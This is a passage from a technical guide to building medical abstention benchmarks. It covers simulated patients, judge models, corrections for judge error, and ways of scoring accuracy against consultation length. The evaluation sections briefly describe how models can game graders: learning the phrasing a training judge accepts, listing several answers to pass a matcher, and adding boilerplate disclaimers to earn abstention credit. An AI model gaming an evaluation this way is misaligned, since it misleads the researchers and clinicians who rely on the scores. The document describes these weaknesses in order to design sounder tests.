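Earlier questions in a conversation can also influence whether a model abstains. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a search tool and conversations of one to nine turns that ended with the same questions. When all the earlier questions were answerable, the model became worse at abstaining on unanswerable final questions as the conversation grew longer. A mix of answerable and unanswerable questions also weakened abstention, but less. When all the earlier questions were unanswerable, abstention stayed stable or improved slightly. The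 model seems to continue the pattern of the earlier questions, though this result comes from one older model.

More text can have a similar effect even without earlier questions. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes 1,500 questions about facts that the patient's records never state, so the right answer is always "insufficient information". All four models abstained less often when they saw the patient's full history of conversations than when they saw only the last visit. Claude Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 93% to 75%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 90% to 70%. A longer history probably contains more details that a model can mistake for an answer.

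These effects matter for medical consultations, where a model may get many useful replies before it asks the question that the patient can't answer. A test could measure them by repeating the same unanswerable case and varying whether the missing fact comes up early or late in the conversation. Each case should also start in a new conversation, so that a run of solvable cases doesn't make the model more likely to answer the next one.

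## Checking the simulated patient or user

The respondent affects both a model's accuracy and the number of turns it takes. Suppose a model asks the sleepless woman how she sleeps, and the respondent adds that she feels hopeless and has lost interest in her work. The model then has enough symptoms to diagnose her after one question, and the test records a short, accurate conversation even though the model's questioning contributed little. If the respondent invents a thyroid condition, a model that reasons correctly from it will get the answer wrong. If the respondent replies "not in my record" to sensible questions, the conversation gets longer, and the model may take the refusals as a sign that it should stop.

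*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) measured how large these effects can be by keeping 300 cases fixed and changing only how the patient talked. In the harder version, each patient had two communication problems, such as poor memory, anxiety or reluctance to mention drinking. Accuracy fell by 15 to 25 percentage points across all seven open-weight models, and their conversations grew 34% to 55% longer.

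### When the record has no answer

When Li and colleagues' respondent has no answer, it adds "please do not ask this question again". The reply is the same whether the patient doesn't know the answer or the exam's author never wrote it down, so a model may give up on a case because of a gap in the exam question.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) describes a test built from real emergency visits for chest pain. If a model requests an investigation that the hospital team never ran, it receives a note that no result is available and is still charged for the request. The log marks these requests so that researchers can count them later.

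The respondent in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) instead makes up a realistic finding that fits the rest of the case, without indicating that it is invented. This removes the hint that a refusal gives, and it works when every case has an answer. In a test with unanswerable cases, however, the respondent might supply the result that the author deleted. A reply such as "I've never had that test" would be safer.

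### Three respondent designs

Li and colleagues compared three designs, all using GPT-3.5:

- **Direct** reads the record as a paragraph and answers the question, with no further instructions.
- **Instruct** has orders to answer truthfully from the record alone, and to say so if the record has no answer.
- **Fact-Select**, the design that MediQ uses in its conversations, copies its reply from the list of single facts.

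They scored factuality by splitting each reply into single statements and calculating the share that the record supports. A statement counts as supported if a program that compares meanings rates its similarity to a listed fact at 0.8 or more, where 1 is the maximum. Relevance measures whether the reply answers the question. To score it, they turned each fact into a question, so that they knew the right reply, and measured how close the respondent's reply came to it in meaning. (Their appendix defines relevance differently, as the share of statements in a reply that match a fact answering the question.)

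Human raters also compared pairs of replies to 500 questions. The last column shows how often they preferred each design, leaving out ties.

| Design | Factuality | Relevance | Preferred by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.9 | 75.5 | 36% |
| Instruct | 62.8 | 78.6 | 37% |
| Fact-Select | 89.1 | 79.9 | 64% |

Choosing from a list helps because the respondent doesn't have to write anything new. In one case, Direct generated an answer that the patient had just started insulin, although she took no medication according to her record. Instruct once responded with advice to the doctor about what to ask. Fact-Select can still pick the wrong fact, but it has little opportunity to invent one.

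The real gain in factuality is probably smaller than 33 points, because copying raises the score. Fact-Select copies from the same list the scoring program uses, while a truthful "Yes" from Direct resembles none of the listed facts and can count as unsupported. The raters' preference suggests that the improvement is real, although Li and colleagues had told them to mark down bare yes-or-no replies.

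### What copying costs in realism

Fact-Select's replies read like clinical notes, for example "Patient denies thoughts of suicide or death". Li and colleagues also tried a version that rewrites the selected facts in the first person, but the simulated patient still gives complete and accurate findings. A model tested this way never has to decide whether a vague reply is good enough to act on, which is a large part of knowing when not to answer.

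Simulated respondents that speak more freely have other faults. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing and too little variety as the most common. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total scores on symptom questionnaires. Across 17 models, the simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less, and on most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. A model can't rule anything out by questioning a patient who reports every symptom to some degree.

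Giving the simulator a real person's symptoms to put into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. This suggests fixing the facts first and letting the language model decide only how and when to state them. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar simulator, in which the conversation can change what the patient is willing to reveal but cannot add clinical facts.

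Mansouri and colleagues instead check every reply against the record and have the simulator rewrite any that contain an invented fact. This cut the rate of invented facts from 24.2% to 6.7%, whereas a simpler check that relied on a prompt alone cut it only to 17.8%. Average realism fell from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5 with the full check, so improving factual accuracy doesn't have to make the simulator much less realistic.

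### Comparing simulated users with people

Two studies from 2026 used people instead of simulated users in τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests such as returning an order.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to work with an agent run by GPT-4o. They chose 18 retail tasks on which the agent's success rate with a simulated user averaged 50%. Its average with the US participants was similar, at 45.2%, but the differences were larger when tasks were grouped by difficulty. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user. The average gap across all difficulty levels was 15.1 points.

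Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. They ran each task five times, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time, so some of these tasks would have gone better on a second attempt with the same simulator.

The choice of simulator also affected the results. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the user, the agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The simulated users matched speakers of Standard American English more closely than speakers of African American Vernacular English, with average gaps of 11.7 and 20.3 points respectively.

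*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, up to 77.8% of the time.

The simulated users tended to give complete details at the start, where a person might give only a name and ask for help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The simulators also pushed back less. People complained and accused the agent of being unreasonable, while simulated users more often tried another approach politely. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. (The researchers counted such wording in all turns, not only after the agent had made a mistake, so this is a loose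 measure of how users react to errors.)

In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on these findings told the simulator to behave more like a person. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but GPT-5-mini's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Both studies used customer-service tasks and neither measured abstention, so applying their results to a medical test of abstention is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. A simulated patient who reveals everything early leaves the model with little reason to defer, and one who never objects doesn't pressure it to abandon a correct final abstention, unlike the user in the stick-or-switch test.

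Some medical evidence suggests that simulated patients differ from people. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical scenarios, most of them with help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. People who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. When GPT-4o played the patient instead, the figure was 60.7%. Results with simulated patients also didn't predict which scenarios people would do well in.

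One reason was that people gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out part of what the model needed, and only seven of those 16 people added more later. But the scores are for the person's final answer, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so many people must have received a good suggestion and not used it. The gap between 60.7% and 34.5% therefore overstates how much worse the models would do at diagnosis with real patients.

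### A simulator that favours one model

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the methods researchers use to judge simulators. They planted ten faults in a simulated user, one at a time, and checked whether four existing evaluation suites scored each faulty version lower. Two of the suites detected six faults and a third detected five. The fourth, adapted from the study of 31 simulators, detected none, perhaps partly because the tasks involved building things like web apps and games rather than handling customer service.

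All four suites missed a simulated user told to excuse one agent's mistakes and praise its work more warmly, although this favouritism changed how the agents ranked. The researchers' own suite detected all ten faults, but they had designed both the faults and the suite. It also barely detected the favouritism when the user showed it in only 10% of conversations with the favoured agents.

A simulated patient could favour one model by giving fuller replies to questions worded in that model's style. A factuality check might not catch this, because every reply could be true to the record. Comparing how many facts each model receives per question isn't enough either, because better questions should get more facts. A builder could instead write one set of questions, reword it in the style of each tested model, and check whether the simulated patient reveals the same facts each time.

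### Checks to run on a respondent

**Factuality and disclosure per turn.** For each reply, the builder should count separately the facts that the record supports, those it doesn't, and those nobody asked for. Separate counts matter because a respondent that reveals almost nothing will also have few invented facts. *MentalHospital* (2026) separates them in a similar way. The builder should leave out greetings and small talk. The physicians who checked the simulator in *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) had to mark such turns as consistent with the record, which raises the score. Even if only 2% of replies contain an invented fact, about 18% of ten-turn conversations will contain at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

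A judge model can count a simulated patient's or user's errors if the builder first tests it on planted errors. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a judge model rated 96.6% of 8,210 medical details as accurate. On 292 details that the researchers had altered, its agreement with human raters was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

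The builder should report the share of **questions the record cannot answer** for each model, separately for answerable and unanswerable cases. If the share is high even for sensible questions, gaps in the record are inflating the turn count. If it is much higher in unanswerable cases, the refusals reveal which cases are unanswerable. Repeated questions should be counted separately, because they can also make the respondent look worse. *DIPSY* (2026) left two models out of an expert review of its simulated patient because those models kept repeating questions that the patient had to deny.

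Repeating the test with a second model as the respondent shows whether the ranking depends on one simulator. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) reports largely the same trends across models whether GPT-4o or DeepSeek-Chat played the patient. If the ranking changes with the respondent, the test can't support it. Even if the ranking stays the same, both simulators may overshare in ways that people don't.

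Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, then reporting whether the agents rank in the same order as they did with simulated users. For abstention, the subset should include unanswerable cases, and the comparison should cover false-answer and false-abstention rates as well as the ranking. Physicians often play the patients in such checks, but they know which symptoms matter, so people without medical training would be a harder and more realistic test.

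### What simulators are good for

The best argument for simulators is that many useful experiments would be impractical without them. Testing 15 models on 1,387 cases, as Mohamed and colleagues did for MedRoundsQA, takes more than 20,000 conversations. Human patients would also get tired, improvise and remember earlier conversations, whereas a simulated patient can start fresh each time. A builder can also delete one fact from the simulated patient's record, or make its memory worse, while keeping everything else the same.

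Simulators are well suited to comparing models. If one model gives false answers to 60% of unanswerable cases and another to 30% with the same simulated respondent, and a second respondent produces similar results, the difference is probably due to the models. The 60% is only an estimate for that respondent. Measuring how often the model would answer real patients without enough information requires a test with people.

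## Grading free-text answers and abstentions

When a conversation ends, the judge must decide whether the model gave an answer and, if it did, whether the answer is right. Suppose the sleepless woman's case ends with "This could be major depression, but I can't tell without a blood test." A judge that only compares this reply with the reference diagnosis may find a match and mark it correct, although the model declined to commit itself. Pan and colleagues avoid this by having their judge identify abstentions first and grade only the remaining replies for correctness.

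### Nearest option or reference answer

Dang and colleagues use two judges to grade answers in KnowGuard. If a question was originally multiple choice, the judge receives the model's free-text answer and the full list of options, without the question or the answer key, and picks the option closest in meaning. The model is right if that option matches the key. If a question was open-ended from the start, the judge compares the answer with a reference answer and writes yes or no.

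The first judge can't favour the right option, because it doesn't know which one that is. But it brings multiple choice back at the grading stage. A wrong answer must still land on some option, and sometimes that will be the right one. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, and a share *g* of its wrong answers lands on the right option, its measured accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*g*

If *g* is one quarter, as chance would produce with four options, a true accuracy of 60% gives a measured score of 70%. The real value of *g* could be lower, because exam authors often use common mistakes as wrong options, and many wrong answers will match one of them. It could also be higher if answers that aren't on the list tend to resemble the right option.

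This judge also makes models look more alike. At the same *g*, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 85%, so its lead over the first model shrinks from 20 points to 15. The judge has to classify abstentions too, so a model that writes "I can't choose a drug yet" can be marked correct by luck.

If the answer key for the sleepless woman's treatment says paroxetine and a model recommends sertraline, the two judges would probably disagree. The nearest-option judge would probably pick paroxetine, the only option in the same drug class, and give full credit. The reference judge would probably write "no" because sertraline is a different drug. Neither judge checks whether sertraline is a sound treatment for her. If the key said trazodone, sertraline would probably fail with both judges.

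Dang and colleagues do not report comparing either judge with human graders. The same judges graded every method, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the accuracy figures.

### Checking answer matching against people

Chandak and colleagues call the reference judge's method answer matching. They first tested it on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition maths questions whose answers a rule-based program can check. They graded one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways and measured how well each agreed with the program.

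| How the model's answer gets its mark | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 matches it to the reference | 0.98 |
| A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters matches it to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges it without a reference | 0.72 |
| The model labels each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| The model takes the ordinary multiple-choice version | 0.26 |

The agreement statistic is Scott's π, which removes the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

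π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which equals *m*² + (1 − *m*)², where *m* is the share of answers marked correct, averaged over the two graders.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a useless grader marks every answer correct. The grader agrees with the truth on 70% of answers, but *m* is 0.85 and *P*ₑ is 0.745, so π is about −0.18, which is worse than chance. A grader that marks 70% of answers correct and agrees with the truth on 95% of them has a π of 0.88. Chandak and colleagues prefer π to the better-known Cohen's κ because, at a fixed level of agreement, κ rises as a grader's share of "correct" marks moves away from the true share, which makes κ too high for lenient graders.

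The true/false method gave the model an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, yet its agreement on individual answers was only 0.43. It wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected, so checking only the averages would miss these mistakes.

No program can check the answers to most questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, so two of the researchers graded about 800 replies for each set by hand. The replies came from four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and the comparison kept only questions that had passed the uniqueness filter. Larger DeepSeek and Llama models that compared each reply with a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. Judges without a reference answer agreed less with the human graders, and multiple-choice results agreed least. For the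 strongest of these judges, more than 80% of the errors came from accepting wrong answers.

This is good evidence that a model can compare an answer with a reference as well as a person can. But the human graders also worked from the reference and lacked the expertise to judge most questions themselves, so they, like the matcher, would have had to reject sertraline. The result therefore doesn't show whether the reference is the only acceptable answer.

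Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could pass the matcher by giving vague answers or several answers at once. Their prompt allows a response to include "additional possible correct answers" as long as it covers everything in the reference. A model that lists depression, thyroid disease and anaemia might therefore pass without choosing between them. A medical test can prevent this by asking for one final diagnosis in a marked field and matching only that field, much as Chandak and colleagues did with final answers. The abstention judge still needs the whole reply, since the model may express uncertainty outside the field.

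Switching from multiple choice to answer matching also changed how the models ranked. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. R1 Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. The switch also removed the answer options, so the change in grading alone didn't cause these shifts. The choice among the three recent matchers tested made no statistically significant difference to the rankings.

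### What counts as an abstention

Deciding whether a reply is an abstention is harder than grading an answer because there is no reference text to compare it with. "I don't know" is easy to classify, but models often hedge. They also add disclaimers to definite answers, or ask a question and suggest a diagnosis in the same message.

The judge prompt in Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench defines abstention broadly. A reply counts as an abstention if it asks for clarification, corrects a false premise, or answers each possible reading of an ambiguous question. If the answer may have changed over time, an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the model's knowledge also counts. A direct answer "without sufficiently expressing caveats or uncertainty" doesn't count, which leaves the judge to decide what is sufficient.

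That definition suits a single-turn test of whether a model notices a problem with the question. In a consultation, it could give a model credit for abstaining just because it ends every reply with "please consult a doctor". A reply that diagnoses the sleepless woman with major depression and tells her to take sertraline is not an abstention, even if it ends with that sentence.

It would be safer for the judge to record separately whether the reply commits to a specific answer and whether it states that the information is insufficient.

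| Reply about the sleepless woman | Commits to an answer? | Says the information is insufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| "Major depression. Please see a doctor." | Yes | No |
| "Probably major depression." | Yes | No |
| "Major depression, though I can't be sure without a blood test." | Yes | Yes |
| "It could be depression or a thyroid problem, and I can't tell which without a blood test." | No | Yes |

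Wen and colleagues' survey calls the third reply a partial abstention. The way such replies are counted can greatly change a test's result. If a model answers plainly in 50 of 100 unanswerable cases, answers with an admission like this in 20 and declines in 30, its false-answer rate is 70% if partial abstentions count as answers and 50% if they don't. It makes sense to report both figures because there is no single right rule.

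The test also has to decide whether a message such as "This sounds like depression. Do you take any medication?" ends the conversation. Kirichenko and colleagues' prompt counts a request for clarification as an abstention, but under a strict reading the diagnosis is a premature commitment and the conversation ends. The test could instead treat the message as a deferral, record the provisional diagnosis and let the patient reply. It could also require the model to label every message as a question, an answer or a final abstention. The labels would remove most of the doubt, but they would remind the model at every turn that it may abstain, and Moon's results showed how much a single line of instructions can affect abstention.

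### How often abstention judges agree with people

To choose their judge, Kirichenko and colleagues had people label 300 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They used half to develop the judge and half to test it. The first three columns below are their results. The last is calculated from those figures, so it is approximate.

| Judge | Accuracy | Share of abstentions it caught | Share of its flags that were right | Share of answers it wrongly flagged |
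|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 | about 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.94 | about 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.96 | about 0.02 |

The three judges have nearly the same accuracy but make different mistakes. The smallest one, which the team chose partly for its low cost, catches more abstentions but also mislabels more answers as abstentions. With 150 test replies, an accuracy of 88% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

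This check is limited because it used only replies from the general-domain datasets, not the maths and science questions, and neither of the models that wrote them was a reasoning model. Another limitation is that the judge's prompt includes the label for whether the model should have abstained. The prompt includes a warning that the label may be noisy, but the judge may still count a borderline reply as an abstention when the question is unanswerable and as an answer when it isn't. Both would inflate the tested model's score, so a new test should leave the label out.

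Li and colleagues used RLAAR to train models to abstain, and GPT-4o to judge the answers. Their training reward was based on the literal word "Abstain", but scoring that way would have been unfair to untrained models, which abstain in other words. On 100 maths examples, half of them unsolvable, the judge agreed with human labels 92% of the time for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and 97% for the trained version. The trained model's replies are probably easier to classify because it learned to use a fixed word.

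The judge made too few errors to explain the effect of the training. On unsolvable maths problems, the abstention score rose from 36% to 77%. Even if all eight disagreements for the untrained model were among the 50 unsolvable examples and shifted the score in the same direction, they would account for only 16 of those 41 percentage points.

Pan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B both to reward their model during training and to score it afterwards. A model trained against a judge can learn whatever phrasing that judge tends to accept, and scoring with the same judge won't reveal this. Pan and colleagues' closest baseline was trained with the same reward, so the problem affects that comparison less than the one with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Using a different judge for the final scoring would help. A version of Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests,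 lets users replace the default judge, although scores from different judges aren't directly comparable.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Small error rates in the judge can badly distort the measured abstention rate when abstentions are rare. Suppose a model abstains on 20% of unanswerable cases, and the judge catches 90% of abstentions but wrongly flags 20% of answers as abstentions. Out of 100 cases, it flags 18 of the 20 abstentions and 16 of the 80 answers. The measured abstention rate is then 34% instead of 20%, and the measured false-answer rate is 66% instead of 80%.

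In general, if *a* is the true abstention rate, *s* the share of abstentions the judge catches and *f* the share of answers it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

*p* = *as* + (1 − *a*)*f*

and solving for *a* gives the correction

*a* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here the formula gives (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20. It comes from medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judges of correctness. It works equally well for abstention. It also applies to the nearest-option judge, with *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.25.

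This judge overestimates the abstention rate of any model whose true rate is below two thirds and underestimates it when the true rate is higher. Models often fail to abstain on unanswerable cases, so an uncorrected judge of this kind will usually make them look more careful than they are.

The values of *s* and *f* have to come from replies that people have labelled. With *m*₁ labelled abstentions, *m*₀ labelled answers and a very large test, the 95% margin of error is roughly

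±1.96 × √[(1 − *a*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *a*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)

With 100 labels of each kind, the corrected 20% has a margin of error of about nine points. Nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about *f*, because most of the replies are answers. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the labels unevenly. In this example, their rule allocates about 147 labels to answers and 53 to abstentions, which reduces the margin to about eight points.

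Labelling equal numbers of replies that the judge did and didn't flag yields plenty of abstentions but distorts *s* and *f*. In this example, it would put *s* at about 95% and *f* at about 33%, and the formula would then return an abstention rate of 2% instead of 20%. Labelling a random sample avoids this, as does weighting each reply by how common its judge label is in the full test. Kirichenko and colleagues used a first-pass judge's labels to choose the replies for their human check, so their published figures shouldn't go straight into the formula.

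The builder could also skip the judge and have people label 200 randomly chosen replies. Counting the abstentions among them gives a margin of about 5.5 points, smaller than with either split above. A judge that was right 90% of the time on both abstentions and answers would give a slightly smaller margin, but only with far more replies to grade than most medical tests have. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with human votes on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies. None was accurate enough to beat using the human labels directly, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

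### When the judge treats models differently

The correction assumes that *s* and *f* are the same for the labelled replies and the test replies. This may not hold when the labels come from one model and the test compares several. Suppose models A and B both abstain on half the cases. A writes "I don't know", which the judge catches 97% of the time, while B writes long explanations of uncertainty, which the judge catches only 70% of the time. If the judge also mistakes 5% of each model's answers for abstentions, the measured abstention rates are 51% for A and 37.5% for B. Correcting both with the average catch rate widens this false gap from 13.5 to about 17 percentage points.

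Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which an LLM judging correctness reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

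Youden's *J*, the difference *s* − *f*, can help show when a shared correction is unreliable. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell the two kinds of reply apart. In the biology comparison, it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by *J*, so any mismatch between the models grows as *J* shrinks. A shared correction can still mislead when the models have similar values of *J*. On maths questions, the two models' values were not clearly different and their true accuracies were almost equal, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

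Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which needs some human-graded replies from each model. It starts from the human-graded score on those replies and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's average score on them and its average on the rest of the test. When the judge is poor, the adjustment gets little weight, so the estimate stays close to the human-graded score. On the biology questions, PPI++ put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

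For abstention, the labelled replies should include samples from every model in the comparison, with separate samples for answerable and unanswerable cases if the judge might treat those differently. Chandak and colleagues' graders took about a minute per reply on MMLU-Pro. At that speed, one person could label 100 replies from each of five models, 500 in total, in a little over eight hours.

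## Scoring accuracy together with the number of turns

A multi-turn test measures each model's accuracy and the number of turns it took. A model can often raise its accuracy by asking more questions, so a higher score may only reflect a longer conversation. If one model gets 73% right in 13 turns and another gets 66% right in six, the better choice depends on how much seven more questions would burden the patient.

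### When another question is worth asking

Decision theory has a standard rule for when to stop: ask again only if the expected gain from the reply exceeds the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this into a stopping rule for language models. The model first gives each possible diagnosis a probability. Call these beliefs *b*, and let *V*(*b*) be the expected value of the best answer it could give now. A question *q* has several possible replies *y*, each of which would change the beliefs to *b*_y. The question is worth

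VoI(*q*) = Σ_y *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*_y) − *V*(*b*)

The model asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds *c*, the penalty for asking one question. Otherwise it answers. If a right answer earns 100 points and a wrong one earns nothing, *V*(*b*) is the probability of the most likely diagnosis, in percent, and the value of a question is the expected gain in accuracy from asking it.

Suppose a model assigns the sleepless woman a 60% chance of depression and a 40% chance of thyroid disease, and could ask about her mood. It estimates a 60% chance that she would report low mood, which would raise the chance of depression to 90%. Otherwise, the chance of depression would fall to 15% and the chance of thyroid disease would rise to 85%. Expected accuracy after the question is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 85% = 88%, which is 28 points higher than if the model answered without asking.

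Now suppose the model could ask about depression in her family. It assigns a one-in-three chance to "yes", which would raise the probability of depression to 70%, while "no" would lower it to 55%. The model would answer "depression" in both cases, so asking would leave its expected accuracy at 60%. A model that is 60% confident should continue if it has a useful question left and stop if it doesn't. A confidence threshold can't distinguish these cases because the model's confidence is the same in both.

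Dong and colleagues' rule looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too early when two questions would change the diagnosis only together. It also needs a list of candidate diagnoses (15 in their medical test) and questions with a fixed set of replies. In an open-ended consultation, the model would have to draw up the list itself, and any disease it left out would not enter the calculation.

Tests of the rule for when to stop asking questions used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, with several different penalties per question. The score was the value of the final action minus the penalties for all questions asked. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and stopping at a confidence threshold, which needed retuning for each task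 and penalty.

The classical version of the problem is Pandora's box, which *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies to generating several answers and keeping the best. Someone pays *c* to open each box, finds a random reward *X*, and keeps the best reward found. The threshold τ for stopping solves

E[max(*X* − τ, 0)] = *c*

so the expected improvement on τ exactly pays for one more box. A higher cost lowers τ and ends the search sooner. Consultations are harder because the value of the next question depends on the earlier replies.

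All these rules assume that the penalty for each turn is known. The stopping rules in MediQ and KnowGuard refer only to confidence. If researchers later subtract points for each turn, a model can score lower simply because it assumed a different penalty. A test that penalizes turns should therefore state the penalty in the prompt. It should also vary the penalty to check whether models respond to it, since they often ignore a stated penalty for wrong answers and may ignore this one too.

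### Ways to report the two results

The simplest approach is to report average accuracy and the average number of turns. These averages rank two systems only when one is at least as good on both. An average also hides very long conversations. *Game of Thought* (2026) therefore measures the worst case, the number of questions needed for the hardest item in a known set. If every yes/no question could split the remaining candidates in half, finding one disease among 16 would take log₂ 16 = 4 questions. The methods it compares needed about two or three turns more than this ideal. An open-ended test has no such minimum, but its results could include how many turns the longest tenth of conversations took.

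Researchers can also compare **accuracy at a fixed number of turns**, such as five. For conversations that end earlier, *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) carries the answer forward on MediQ, so an answer given at turn 3 also counts at turns 4 and 5. Conversations still running at turn 5 are harder to score. Researchers can count the case as not yet right, or they can force an answer, which tests whether the model can answer correctly at that point but overrides its decision to wait.

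The second choice causes trouble if researchers then average over turns. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, define an area under the curve as the mean accuracy over all turns:

AUC = (1/*T*) Σₖ acc@*k*

where acc@*k* is the share of problems solved by turn *k*. They used it for maths, programming and puzzles, where a program checks each attempt and the model tries again after feedback. In a consultation, the same measure can reward premature commitment. Suppose one model answers every case at turn 1 and gets 50% right, while another waits until turn 6 and gets 80% right. Over ten turns the hasty model scores 50. The patient one scores 0 for five turns and 80 for five, an average of 40. Over 20 turns it would score 60 and win. The researchers' choice of *T* sets a hidden price on waiting, which at *T* = 10 is 8 points per turn for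 a model that is right 80% of the time.

Cupiał and colleagues also found that models can improve over turns without new information. On olympiad maths problems, models gained an average of 20.7 points over ten attempts when they just tried again, compared with 36.9 points when they had feedback from the best available teacher model. Diagnosis tests that let a model revise its answer need a similar control, in which the model answers again without receiving new information.

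Plotting accuracy at several confidence thresholds avoids having to pick one conversation length. Li and colleagues did this for MediQ, with the average number of questions on the other axis. Higher thresholds produced longer conversations and better accuracy. When every patient was asked the same number of questions, accuracy eventually fell as that number rose. Such a plot shows which rule for when to stop asking questions is more accurate at the same average length, and whether that changes as conversations get longer.

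The plot should include a point for the model's accuracy when it asks no questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the MedQA cases fell from about 46% with the opening facts alone to 42% when it could also ask questions under the implicit rule, so asking questions lowered its score even before counting the extra turns. A model without an adjustable threshold contributes only one point to the plot. Researchers who pick the best threshold should do so on separate cases, because choosing it on the test cases favours thresholds that do well there by chance.

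The area under this second curve summarizes it in one number, but the result depends on the range of consultation lengths included. A rule that never asks more than five questions has no curve beyond five. Two rules whose curves cross can have equal areas, although one is better for short consultations and the other for long ones.

The remaining option is to subtract a price for each turn:

score = *A* − *cT*

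where *A* is accuracy in percent, *T* is the average number of turns and *c* is the price of a turn in percentage points. Two systems tie when *c* = (*A*₁ − *A*₂) / (*T*₁ − *T*₂). This gives a full ranking at any chosen price, and readers who disagree with the price can recalculate the score from the two averages.

### KnowGuard's main results

Dang and colleagues report accuracy and the average number of turns for KnowGuard and its baselines on their three sets of converted cases, ioAfriMedQA, ioMedQA and ioCRAFT-MD. The table shows the versions with written reasoning and repeated sampling. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then average turns. The long-context baseline retrieves whole medical documents for the model to read.

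| Rule | ioAfriMedQA | ioMedQA | ioCRAFT-MD | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 64.55, 13.82 | 72.92, 13.00 | 70.01, 12.21 | 69.16, 13.01 |
| Five-point scale | 61.36, 5.31 | 65.52, 6.26 | 66.34, 5.56 | 64.41, 5.71 |
| Numerical | 58.33, 2.63 | 64.23, 4.61 | 61.51, 4.98 | 61.36, 4.07 |
| Long context | 56.80, 1.16 | 59.37, 3.30 | 58.61, 3.29 | 58.26, 2.58 |
| KnowGuard | 73.20, 5.30 | 74.12, 5.40 | 71.96, 6.51 | 73.09, 5.74 |

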